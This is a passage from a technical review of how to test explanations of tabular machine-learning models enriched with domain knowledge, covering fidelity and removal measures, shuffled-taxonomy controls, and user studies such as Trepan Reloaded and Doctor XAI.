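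The extraction step makes mistakes too. When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand, 94 were fully correct. He and Martens used a majority vote among five language models, which improved the results for four of the five writing models. Their check also counts a missing value as correct, so "Your debt is high" passes, while "your debt is €9,000" fails if the figure is wrong. When they added a step to make the text flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

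The SHAP table can't confirm or refute background reasons that an explanation adds, such as alcohol use, so these need their own checks. *How good is my story?* treats them separately and explores perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, as a test. He and Martens tried this and found it uninformative, which makes sense because a false reason can still be predictable.

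Suppose an applicant scores 0.34 in the ten-column loan model and the average applicant scores 0.60. Missed payments contribute −0.20, existing debt −0.08, a temporary job −0.03 and income +0.05. The other columns contribute nothing. The table shows a check for each kind of error, with amounts measured against the average applicant.

| Error | Before | Check | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or reversed sign | "Your income counted against you." | Compare each stated direction with the attribution. | "Your income raised your score by 0.05." |
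| Lost size | "Missed payments and your temporary job lowered your score." | Require an amount for every column named. | "Missed payments lowered your score by 0.20 and your temporary job by 0.03." |
| Concept too broad | "Your finances lowered your score." | List the columns under the concept, with their attributions. | "Your debt lowered your score by 0.08, but your income raised it by 0.05." |
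| True fact that the model did not use | "You were refused partly because you moved recently." | Match every reason to a column with an attribution. | "Background, not used by the model: you moved recently." |
| Gap treated as a fact | "You have never had a loan before." | Ask about facts that the graph doesn't contain. | "The bank has no record of an earlier loan." |
| Invented cause | "Your temporary job makes you likely to miss payments." | Have a person mark every claim about the world and look for separate evidence. | "Your temporary job lowered your score by 0.03." |
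| Unsupported promise | "A permanent job would raise your score by 0.03." | Change the column and run the model again. | "With a permanent job, the model would give you 0.36." |

Only the last check runs the model. The others compare the text with the attributions or the source data, so they can't detect an attribution that misdescribes the model.

Developers can also avoid some errors by having a program, rather than the language model, write the numbers. In NEURON, a program writes part of the text about each column's value and effect before the language model assembles the narrative. The narratives still omitted items, but a lender could print the program's sentences unchanged and use the language model only to explain what the terms mean.

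## Checking that the explanation still describes the model

The text of an explanation can match its attributions even when the attributions misdescribe the model. To find out whether added knowledge has made an explanation less faithful, the developer has to run the model and compare the explanation with one made without that knowledge.

### Comparing explanations with and without the knowledge

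The comparison takes five steps:

1. Fix the model and set aside test cases that neither explanation has used. Include unusual but real ones, such as applicants who left the employment question blank.
2. Produce one explanation without the taxonomy or graph and one with it. Keep the method, size limit and random seeds the same.
3. Score both explanations on the same test cases.
4. Repeat with a shuffled taxonomy and with a deliberately wrong link.
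5. Report the difference on each measure, how much it varies between runs, and the cases on which the two explanations disagree most.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Each version of Doctor XAI generated its own test patients, so part of the ontology's apparent benefit probably came from an easier test. Confalonieri and colleagues found hardly any difference in fidelity between Trepan and Trepan Reloaded, but their comparison lacks the controls in step 4.

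The developer should also fix each test's settings in advance. Velmurugan and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on evaluating explanations of tabular models and found 20 different criteria. They warn that fidelity results often change when researchers adjust the test's settings, so a good score may depend more on those settings than on how faithful the explanation is.

### Fidelity on real and generated cases

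If $f$ is the model, $g$ the surrogate and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the test cases, then

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{m}\,\bigl|\{\,j : g(z_j) = f(z_j)\,\}\bigr|$$

The result depends heavily on the choice of test cases. The lender's model, for example, approves everyone with a good postcode and ignores missed payments. A surrogate built with a taxonomy that leaves out postcodes approves everyone with no missed payments. The two columns match in 95% of rows, so the surrogate differs from the model only on the other 5%.

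| Cases | Good postcode, none missed | Good postcode, some missed | Bad postcode, none missed | Bad postcode, some missed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 observed applicants | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 95% |
| 1,000 generated applicants, columns independent and even | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

The surrogate agrees with the model only in the first and last groups. On the generated cases it does no better than chance, whereas a tree that tests postcode scores 100% on both sets. The taxonomy has replaced the model's only reason with a false one, yet fidelity measured on observed applicants alone drops by only five percentage points. Checking the 50 observed applicants whose columns differ would also reveal the problem, because the surrogate is wrong about all of them.

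Both figures are correct. The first estimates how often the surrogate will match the model on similar applicants, and the second tests whether the surrogate and the model respond to the same column. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, note that faithfulness depends on the data and may need measuring again in each new setting. They suggest that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. If the lender expands to a region where postcodes and missed payments are unrelated, the surrogate's fidelity could fall to 50% there.

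Varying columns independently can produce impossible rows, but here all four combinations of postcode and payment history can occur.

Dasgupta and colleagues also measure consistency, the chance that the model gives the same output to two cases with the same explanation. SHAP passes this test automatically because its attributions add up to the model's score. Passing therefore doesn't show that SHAP has divided the credit correctly among the columns.

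### Agreement near a single case

Fidelity over all cases can hide a poor explanation of one person's decision. For a study of trust, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, defined an F-score that measures agreement near one case. (It is unrelated to the F1 score.) If $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are altered copies of the case and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance chosen by the user,

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\,\bigl|\{\,j : |f(z_j) - g(z_j)| < \varepsilon\,\}\bigr|$$

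An F-score of 1 means the simple model comes close enough on every copy. LIME's explanation of the approved applicant in the three-column loan model shows how much the settings matter. Its linear fit is off by 0.26 for that applicant, 0.30 for the three people who differ from the applicant in one column, 0.15 for the three who differ in two, and 0.59 for the one who differs in all three.

| Tolerance | F-score over all eight applicants | F-score over the approved applicant and the three nearest |
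|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.875 | 1 |

The same explanation can therefore look perfect or worthless, and an F-score is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance and how the developer generated the copies. Like fidelity, the F-score compares only outputs, so it can't show whether the reasons match. It also requires an explanation that predicts a score, so it can't assess a statement such as "finances mattered most".

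### Removing the columns under a concept

A removal test checks whether the model depends on the columns that an explanation names. The developer replaces those columns with values from a comparison case and runs the model again. If $s$ is the model's score and $R$ is the set of columns under the named concept, two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

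$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x \text{ with only } R)$$

High comprehensiveness means the score falls a lot without the concept. Lower sufficiency is better because a low value means the concept alone nearly preserves the score.

The two measures can rank different explanations first. For example, a model might add 0.4 to an applicant's score for a secure job and 0.6 if finances and payment record are both good. An applicant who has all three gets a score of 1, and the comparison case, which has none, gets 0.

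| Concept named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Employment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Finances scores better on comprehensiveness, while employment scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of the measures comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity.

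Infidelity tests the size of attributions. In a simple version, the developer removes various sets of columns $S$ and averages

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \bigl[s(x) - s(x \text{ without } S)\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

The first term is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the term in brackets is the actual drop. In the three-column loan model, removing any columns lowers the approved applicant's score from 1 to 0. The table gives the average error for two ways of dividing the credit.

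| What the test removes | Adding Shapley values | groupShapley or Owen value |
|---|---|---|
| Finances, payment record, or both | 0.185 | 0.167 |
| Any set of columns (seven sets) | 0.238 | 0.250 |

An explanation that groups income and savings as "finances" looks more faithful when the test also groups them than when the test can separate them. A developer who tests only whole concepts will therefore tend to favour explanations built from those concepts, so running both kinds of test is worthwhile.

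Other measures replace the squared error with a correlation. Four of the ten faithfulness measures in *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) are correlations between summed attributions and changes in the output. A correlation shows whether larger attributions go with larger effects, but it would not change if every attribution were halved.

Removal can also miss a reason when another reason is enough to produce the same decision. If a model approves anyone with either good finances or a clean payment record, removing one of them from an applicant who has both doesn't change the decision. The developer has to remove both to see that the model uses them. With many columns, the score may rise and fall as the developer removes more of them, which *CID* (2025) attributes to possible interactions, correlations or nonlinear effects.

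### Known reasons and stability

With a real model, nobody has a list of the correct reasons to compare with an explanation. The developer can instead write a model by hand, such as one that uses only postcode, so that the correct reasons are known, and run the whole explanation procedure on it. Two simple scores are the share of the correct reasons that the explanation includes and the share of the included reasons that are correct. The surrogate that tests missed payments scores 0 on both, despite its 95% fidelity.

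*XAI-Units* (2025) offers unit tests of this general kind for attribution methods. But the model must make its predictions for the intended reasons, which training doesn't guarantee. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* describes a simulated network with three strongly predictive nodes and three weakly predictive ones. After ordinary training, the nodes' weights did not adequately reflect the difference. Even a perfect result on a handmade model shows only that the method can work on that kind of model, which may be much simpler than the real one.

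Handmade models are also useful for testing the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the chance that it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Because the developer knows the reasons behind a handmade model's predictions, they can pair correct explanations with corrupted ones and count how often each measure rates the correct one higher.

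Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If $e(x)$ is the list of attributions for case $x$, and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are slightly altered copies, then

$$\text{average sensitivity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert e(x_j) - e(x)\rVert$$

Maximum sensitivity is the largest of these changes instead of the average, so it can reveal a rare but serious jump. Neither the maximum nor the average measures faithfulness. An explanation that always gives "finances" as the reason is perfectly stable, and a taxonomy with a few broad concepts can come close to this. Some sudden changes are also correct, for instance when an applicant's income crosses a threshold in the model.

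The developer should also rerun the explainer with different random seeds while keeping the same trained model, since a retrained network may actually rely on different columns.

### Shuffled and deliberately wrong knowledge

An explanation with few concepts may score well on faithfulness whether or not the concepts are the right ones. The developer can test this with shuffled taxonomies, which keep the number of concepts, their sizes and the levels of the hierarchy but assign the columns at random. The developer builds an explanation from each of perhaps 100 shuffled taxonomies and counts how many score as well as the explanation built from the real one. If many do, grouping the columns by meaning has not made the explanation more faithful, although the concept names may still help readers.

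The three-column loan model gives such a result. groupShapley gives each concept 1/2, and the infidelity for whole concepts is 0.167, whichever two columns share a concept. Nothing in the model supports pairing income with savings rather than with missed payments. "Finances" may be a useful heading for an applicant, but the explanation shouldn't suggest that the model combines income and savings in a special way.

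The closest precedent comes from biology, where researchers build knowledge into the model instead of adding it afterwards. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, studied neural networks whose connections or inputs follow known biological pathways (groups of genes that work together). They replaced the pathways with random links, keeping the same proportion of missing connections. None of the 15 models predicted significantly better with the real pathways, and three predicted better with the random ones.

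The random networks' explanations were also about as plausible. In one comparison, 21 of the 100 most important features were known to be tumour-related when the network used real pathways, and 20 were when it used random links. Finding well-known genes in the list is therefore no evidence that the pathways improved the explanation. A taxonomy may still be useful in a post-hoc explanation, but testing this requires a control with random links.

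A concept can also rank highly because of its position in the knowledge source. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* used deterministic inputs and shuffled labels, and found this effect for some nodes in networks built from biological knowledge. A developer could similarly train a copy of the loan model on shuffled outcomes and explain it. If finances still rank first, this may be because the taxonomy puts so many columns under that concept.

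The second control deliberately links a column to the wrong concept. In the ten-column loan table, moving missed payments to "employment" raises the importance of that concept by 0.08 and lowers that of "payment record" to zero. A removal test won't catch the mistake, because removing the columns listed under employment now also removes missed payments, so the score falls just as the explanation predicts. The test has to start from what the concept means. Someone who hasn't seen the mapping can pick applicants and change only their jobs. If their scores barely move, the importance given to employment must come from something else.

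To catch a wrong rule, such as one that forbids any change to RISK_IX, some test cases must break it.

None of the reported experiments with Doctor XAI, Trepan Reloaded and Concept Tree includes a shuffled hierarchy or a deliberately wrong link. If readers find explanations with these errors as convincing as the originals, they are responding to the wording or the taxonomy, and their approval is not evidence about the model.

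### Testing what a pattern of attributions means

People can also read too much into correct numbers. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, describe a clinician who sees an explanation that highlights fat in the liver and assumes that the model has learned to recognise fatty liver disease. Their procedure, semantic match, turns such an assumption into a hypothesis and tests it:

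1. Write the hypothesis as "if A, then B", where A selects the cases and B says what their attributions should look like.
2. Choose a way to measure the distance $d$ between two explanations, and a reference case $c$ that satisfies the hypothesis.
3. Calculate the median distance between the other explanations and the reference, $\text{median}_i\; d(e_i, e_c)$. A small value means that the explanations are alike.
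4. Check how well this distance separates cases that satisfy the hypothesis from cases that don't. The AUC measures this, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Cinà and colleagues tried this on an artificial table with two continuous columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a yes/no column, $x_3$. The outcome was positive when

$$x_1x_3 - (1-x_3)x_1 + x_2 > 0$$

A higher $x_1$ helps when $x_3$ is 1 and hurts when $x_3$ is 0. The researchers trained a random forest, which predicted the outcome almost perfectly, and calculated SHAP values. They hypothesized that $x_1$ gets a positive attribution if $x_1$ is negative and $x_3$ is 0.

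| Attributions included in the distance | AUC | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| All three columns | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ only | 0.92 | 0.09 |

They left out $x_2$ in the second test because it had nothing to do with the hypothesis, and concluded that the match was reasonable. The AUC supports this, but the smaller median distance is weaker evidence because they used ordinary straight-line distance, which can only shrink or stay the same when a column is left out. There is also no fixed value below which a distance counts as a match.

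The procedure could expose the wrong link in the loan table. A natural hypothesis is that "Employment" lowers an unemployed applicant's score. For an unemployed applicant with no missed payments, the job column might contribute −0.03 and the wrongly linked payment column +0.05. "Employment" would then raise the score by 0.02, contradicting the hypothesis. However, Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on faithful attributions. If SHAP misrepresents the model, attributions that match the hypothesis can reinforce a false belief.

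### Whether the measures agree

The best recent evidence on tabular data suggests that an explanation method's rank depends on the measure used. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one column at a time with its average and records the change in the model's output.

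The paper measures faithfulness in two ways. Faithfulness Estimate checks whether changes in the prediction match the attributions, and Selectivity checks how the prediction changes as columns are removed in order of importance. The table shows the range of average scores across groups of models with similar accuracy.

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is steadier) |
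|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.89 to 1.46 |
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.02 to 0.64 |

Faithfulness Estimate separates the methods clearly, but Selectivity hardly does. Within any one group of models, the methods' average Selectivity scores differed by at most about 0.04. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation did so well on Faithfulness Estimate because both work by changing columns and seeing how the output changes. LIME was much steadier than Kernel SHAP but usually scored lower on Faithfulness Estimate. LIME's results may partly reflect the narrow neighbourhood the researchers chose.

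Sarpong and Commey cite earlier evidence that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, so an explanation method that ranks first on one measure may rank last on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where the results disagree. The measures need to work in different ways, because *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a study of explanations for images, found that measures with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods alike.

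Explanations can also differ even when their scores are similar. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) tested four attribution methods on databases of several linked tables. On a database of clinical trials, Kernel SHAP and another method chose partly different columns as the most important fifth, with a similarity of 0.68 out of 1. Yet the predictions changed by similar amounts whichever method's columns were kept or removed.

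Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because each tests a different claim, so the choice of measure should depend on the explanation's purpose. They examine a method from the American bank Wells Fargo that groups columns into reasons for refusing credit and selects the reasons with the largest Shapley values. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 when they occur together, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

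The Shapley calculation gives the first two reasons only 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons omits them and names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the omitted reasons would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either one on the notice. The notice may faithfully describe how the Shapley method divides the risk among the reasons, but it is a poor guide for someone who wants to know which single correction would lower their risk the most.

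### When the model and the knowledge conflict

A faithful explanation can reveal a conflict between the model and domain knowledge, and an explainer should not resolve it by choosing the more familiar reason. Suppose a loan model appears to raise the score of applicants with more existing debt, while the bank's handbook treats debt as a risk. An honest explanation would read: "Your existing debt raised your score. The bank's lending rules treat debt as a risk, and staff are investigating the difference."

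The investigation should begin with the explanation, since it may be wrong too. In one of Cinà and colleagues' image experiments, a neural network judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with the others, with 91.5% accuracy. The correct answer depended only on the red shape and on the largest and smallest shapes, but these generally received less than half of the total SHAP contribution. The researchers concluded that the network relied on spurious patterns. SHAP may instead have described the network inaccurately. Changing the rest of the image and running the network again would help to distinguish between these explanations.

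| Where the fault may lie | How it could produce the conflict about debt | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The mapping reverses the direction of the debt column | Raise some applicants' debt and run the model again |
| Data | The column includes the loan itself, which only approved applicants receive | Find out when and how the bank recorded the values |
| Model | Most past applicants with debt came from one wealthy district | Compare the model's scores and actual repayments within the same district |
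| Knowledge | The handbook overlooks people who repay small debts reliably | Compare its rule with repayment records and consult an expert |

The data fault in the table is an example of leakage, in which a column contains information that would not be available when the model makes a real decision. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues note that a column's unexpectedly high importance can reveal leakage. The knowledge source may also be wrong or incomplete. Caranzano and colleagues point out that pathway databases cover only some genes and don't show how pathways change during disease. A model that relies on a gene outside the database may therefore have detected a real effect.

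A lender may also have a legal duty to state the model's actual reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite the official interpretation of the American rules, under which the reasons for a refusal must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also forbids leaving out a principal reason. A lender therefore can't cite missed payments instead of postcode just because that sounds more reasonable, or omit RISK_IX because the taxonomy has no concept for it.

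If the knowledge is wrong, the developer corrects it and recalculates the explanation for the same model. If the data or the model is wrong, fixing it produces a new model, which needs its own explanation and tests. Applicants the old model rejected still need an explanation of that model, including its mistake.

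## Testing whether people understand the explanation

A bank can confirm that an explanation describes its model accurately, but it needs experiments with people to find out whether applicants can use the explanation. Few researchers have run such experiments on explanations with added domain knowledge, and their results conflict.

### Size, performance, ratings and trust

Researchers usually measure one or more of four outcomes: the size of the explanation, how well people perform tasks with it, how well they think they understand it, and how much they trust the model afterwards.

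Size is the cheapest to measure because a program can calculate it without any participants. It does affect readers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations, repeated variables and more concepts slowed people down and left them less satisfied. But "NMP = 0" is shorter than "you have missed payments" and much harder to understand. The result also depends on the formula. Confalonieri and colleagues score a tree with $n$ leaves and $b$ branches on the paths to them as

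$$U = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{5} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{b}{25}$$

*Improving decision trees with domain ontologies* (Llugiqi, 2022) used this formula to compare two breast-cancer trees and found the second 9% simpler than the first. The difference was 49% under an older formula that counts nodes, surplus branches and conditions.

People can perform worse with explanations they rate higher. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 49 laypeople explanations of heart disease predictions. Some explanations covered only one patient's path through a decision tree, and others listed all the tree's rules for high risk. After reading each one, participants marked which of the patient's features were important in the model.

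| Explanation | Self-rated understanding (0 to 1) | Features marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 0.66 | 12% |
| One path, small tree | 0.71 | 7% |
| One path, larger tree | 0.67 | 13% |
| All rules, small tree | 0.72 | 19% |
| All rules, larger tree | 0.74 | 30% |

People made the most errors with the explanation that had the highest rating. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, but most of the differences in errors between the tree explanations were. Part of the gap in errors may come from the scoring. When an explanation listed all the rules, the correct answer was every feature in the tree, so people who marked only the features relevant to the given patient lost points.

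Asking for several ratings does not necessarily give a better test of understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that people tend to judge an explanation as good or poor overall, and that their trust in it strongly predicts their satisfaction. High scores for trust, clarity and satisfaction may therefore reflect one general impression.

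Trust does not measure understanding. Someone who learns that a lender scores applicants by postcode may understand the model and trust it less for that reason.

### Predicting what the model will do

A participant can answer many test questions by reading the explanation correctly, without learning anything true about the model. A better test is to give people new cases, ask them to predict what the model will decide, and compare their predictions with the model's output.

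In the lending example, the surrogate tests missed payments, but the lender's model scores by postcode. A participant who follows the surrogate without a mistake gets 100% if the researcher marks answers against the surrogate, but 95% if they are marked against the model. All the errors concern applicants for whom postcode and payment history lead to different decisions, so the new cases need to include plenty of these applicants.

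Some participants should receive no explanation, since people can often guess a lender's decisions from common sense. The researcher should also balance approvals and refusals in the test cases. If the model approves 80% of them, someone who always answers "approved" will score 80%.

Sivaprasad and colleagues came close to this test. They asked people to rate whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient, but did not ask anyone to predict what it would do.

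### The Trepan Reloaded experiment

The most direct evidence that an ontology helps readers comes from Confalonieri and colleagues' test of Trepan Reloaded, which favours columns linked to general concepts. Of the 63 participants, 34 saw trees about loans and 29 saw trees about heart disease. The study reused the twelve small, medium and large trees from the fidelity measurements, and participants weren't told which ones had been built using the ontology.

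Participants did four tasks:

1. Classification: use the tree to decide the outcome for a described person.
2. Inspection: judge whether a statement about the tree is true, such as whether a man's level of education affects his eligibility for a loan.
3. Comparison: say which of two trees of similar size is easier to understand.
4. Empowerment: find an action, if there is one, that would change the outcome for a described person.

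| Task | Measure | Without ontology | With ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Average time | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Average time | 28.4 s | 21.3 s |
| | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| | Average time | 117.5 s | 57.8 s |

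Participants were also more confident in their answers when they used the ontology trees. In the comparison task, they preferred these trees when the trees were small or medium-sized, but for large trees the preference was clear only for loans. The improvement in empowerment answers was also statistically clear only for loans.

The average times exaggerate the typical saving because a few people took very long over the plain trees. For classification, the average was 43 seconds, with a standard deviation of 65. But the researchers also analysed the logarithm of the times for correct answers, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and people were still faster with the ontology trees.

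The ontology trees were slightly smaller, but their advantage in the classification and inspection tasks remained when the researchers accounted for tree complexity.

### Why the experiment does not settle the question

The participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Twenty-eight of the 63 had a PhD, and 47 already knew something about decision trees. A typical loan applicant might find both kinds of tree harder to understand, and the ontology might help them more or less than it helped these participants.

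A more serious problem is that the trees tested different columns. The loan trees built with the ontology, for example, could not include credit history or education. Some questions may therefore have been easier because of the trees' content. With only six trees of each kind, one or two awkward plain trees could produce much of the difference. The statistical analysis allowed for variation between participants but not between individual trees or questions, so the low p-values are some evidence that other people would do better with these particular ontology trees, but much weaker evidence about trees for other models.

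There was also no control with trees built from a shuffled ontology. If people had done equally well with those trees, the benefit would have come from the change of columns, not from the preference for general concepts.

Finally, the researchers scored answers against the tree. The correct answer to the statement about education must be "false" for any loan tree built with the ontology. A participant could answer correctly and still be wrong about the neural network. Similarly, nobody ran the network to check whether the actions people found in the empowerment task would change its decision.

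The trees' fidelity gives a rough idea of how well participants would have predicted the network. If people read the tree correctly with probability $r$, the tree matches the network with probability $F$, there are two possible outcomes, and the two kinds of error are independent, then the chance of predicting the network correctly is

$$rF + (1-r)(1-F)$$

The second term covers cases where a reading mistake cancels a mistake in the tree. Averaged over loans and heart disease, fidelity was about 91.0% without the ontology and 90.4% with it. Combining these figures with the classification scores gives about 80% for the plain trees and 86% for the ontology trees. The easier reading would therefore probably outweigh the small loss of fidelity on typical cases, but it might not on cases where credit history decides the outcome.

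### Llugiqi's larger follow-up

Llugiqi repeated the four tasks with 234 people, using three questionnaires about heart disease, breast cancer, and kidney disease with hepatitis. Their average age was 23, compared with 33 in the earlier study, and 71% knew about decision trees.

The thesis compares several sources of knowledge. One was a small ontology built by hand from the table's columns, as Confalonieri and colleagues had done. For heart disease, the ontology had the same number of classes and axioms as theirs. Another was an existing medical ontology with the missing columns added. The last was a set of extracts from SNOMED CT.

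In the SNOMED CT extracts, the columns' concepts are all at the bottom of the hierarchy, so Trepan Reloaded's formula gives every column the same value. Llugiqi therefore devised a "relevance score", which is higher for a column whose concept has many links to other concepts or is close to a concept that does.

| Trees | Classification | Inspection | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ontology | 85%, 76 s | 77%, 47 s | 43%, 66 s |
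| Hand-built ontology, original formula | 84%, 38 s | 65%, 32 s | 40%, 77 s |
| Extended ontology, original formula | 82%, 35 s | 69%, 32 s | – |
| Extended ontology, relevance score | 68%, 44 s | 69%, 44 s | – |
| SNOMED CT, relevance score | 83%, 46 s | 71%, 46 s | 61%, 71 s |

The test of the hand-built ontology is the closest to a replication of Trepan Reloaded, and the ontology did not raise the share of correct answers in any task. People classified cases faster with it than with the plain trees, but a few very slow answers may explain the difference, because times for the plain trees averaged 76 seconds with a standard deviation of 334.

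Llugiqi concludes that the SNOMED CT trees were easier to understand and led to more correct answers. The table supports this only for the empowerment task, where correct answers rose by 18 percentage points, the same increase that Confalonieri and colleagues found. In the other two tasks, people did slightly better without an ontology, and their ratings of the plain and SNOMED CT trees were almost identical (4.33 and 4.34 out of 5 for classification). The rise in the empowerment task may depend on whether a tree happened to test things that a patient can change.

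Only the breast-cancer questionnaire included the extended ontologies, and the hand-built ontologies did not cover kidney disease or hepatitis, so the averages being compared mix different diseases and participants. The thesis also gives no significance tests for these differences. The comparison does not confirm that ontologies make trees easier to read, nor is it strong evidence that they make them harder to read.

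### Adding context to attributions

Knowledge can also accompany an explanation without changing which columns appear in it. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. Participants had to advise Marianne, a fictional 43-year-old, about the price of her car insurance. They each saw cards showing how much each fact about her had raised or lowered the price, according to SHAP.

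Some participants also saw three kinds of context. An introduction described how the system set prices and how to read the cards. Each card had a general comment from an insurance expert on why that fact can affect a price. An extra card explained that the model did not use gender. Separately, some participants could explore the explanation by sorting the cards and seeing the price for other values, such as a different car.

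| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards with context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards with exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Cards with both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Across all versions, context clearly raised satisfaction, from 3.96 to 4.68 (p = 0.0003). Correct answers rose from 14.34 to 15.49, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Satisfaction rose about twice as much as understanding, measured in standard deviations. The version people liked best was not the one they understood best.

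The experiment can't show how much the expert's comments contributed, because everyone who saw them also saw the introduction and the gender card. Some questions required participants to judge whether a fact affected Marianne's price and whether its effect would differ for someone else. The introduction and the gender card may have helped with these even if the expert's comments did not. Bove and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to compare the three kinds of context.

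### How healthcare workers responded to Doctor XAI

People may rely on an explanation they find confusing. In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues tested Doctor XAI's interface on 41 healthcare workers, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each participant estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack, saw the AI's prediction, and could then revise the estimate. They did this for two patients, once with an explanation and once without.

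If $I$ is the first estimate, $F$ the final one and $A$ the AI's suggestion, the weight given to the advice is

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{|F-I|}{|A-I|}$$

A value of 0 means the person ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The median was 0.12 without the explanation and 0.33 with it (p = 0.003). The researchers counted the AI's suggestion as 100%, so someone who started at 40% would typically move to 47% without an explanation and 60% with one.

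The explanation did not significantly change participants' confidence, their stated trust in the system or their intention to use it. Almost all preferred having an explanation, but many complained that it contained too much information or that the ICD-9 disease codes were confusing. One wrote, "It is not an explanation, it just highlights the higher risk codes".

The AI's prediction was correct for every patient in the test, so relying on it more always improved the estimate. If the prediction had been wrong, relying on it more would have made the estimate worse. The experiment also didn't include an explanation made without the ontology for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether ICD-9 helped. The complaints suggest that a hierarchy can be useful for choosing test cases even if its terms are poorly suited to readers.

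Panigutti and colleagues then redesigned the interface. Doctors now see a sentence in ordinary language first, can ask for a timeline of the relevant diagnoses, and see the codes only when they point at a diagnosis. Ten members of the research team judged the new version easier to use, but the team did not repeat the experiment with healthcare workers.

### Familiar explanations and misplaced trust

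Han and colleagues tested separately how trust depends on an explanation's faithfulness and on its agreement with what the reader already knows. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, judged image classifiers. The explanations highlighted either the part of each image that an expert would look at or an irrelevant part. They came with an F-score, the researchers' measure of faithfulness, which was either very high or very low. Participants then recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to 2.

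The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, how to tell male from female butterflies. The table shows how much each property changed the average trust score. The last column, calculated from the others, compares an unfaithful explanation that highlights the expected area with a faithful one that doesn't.

| Group | Effect of agreement: faithful / unfaithful explanation | Effect of faithfulness: expected / unexpected area | Unfaithful but expected, minus faithful but unexpected |
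|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople: doctors, butterflies | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80* | −0.55 |
| Laypeople: students, X-rays | 0.23 / 0 | 0.32 / 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Experts: students, butterflies | 1.50* / 1.05* | 0.50 / 0.05 | +1.00 |
| Experts: doctors, X-rays | 1.81* / 1.11* | 0.82 / 0.11 | +1.00 |

\* Statistically significant after allowing for 36 tests.

Whether an explanation agreed with experts' knowledge changed their trust by more than a point in every comparison in the table, while faithfulness had no significant effect. Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four results clearly supports this.

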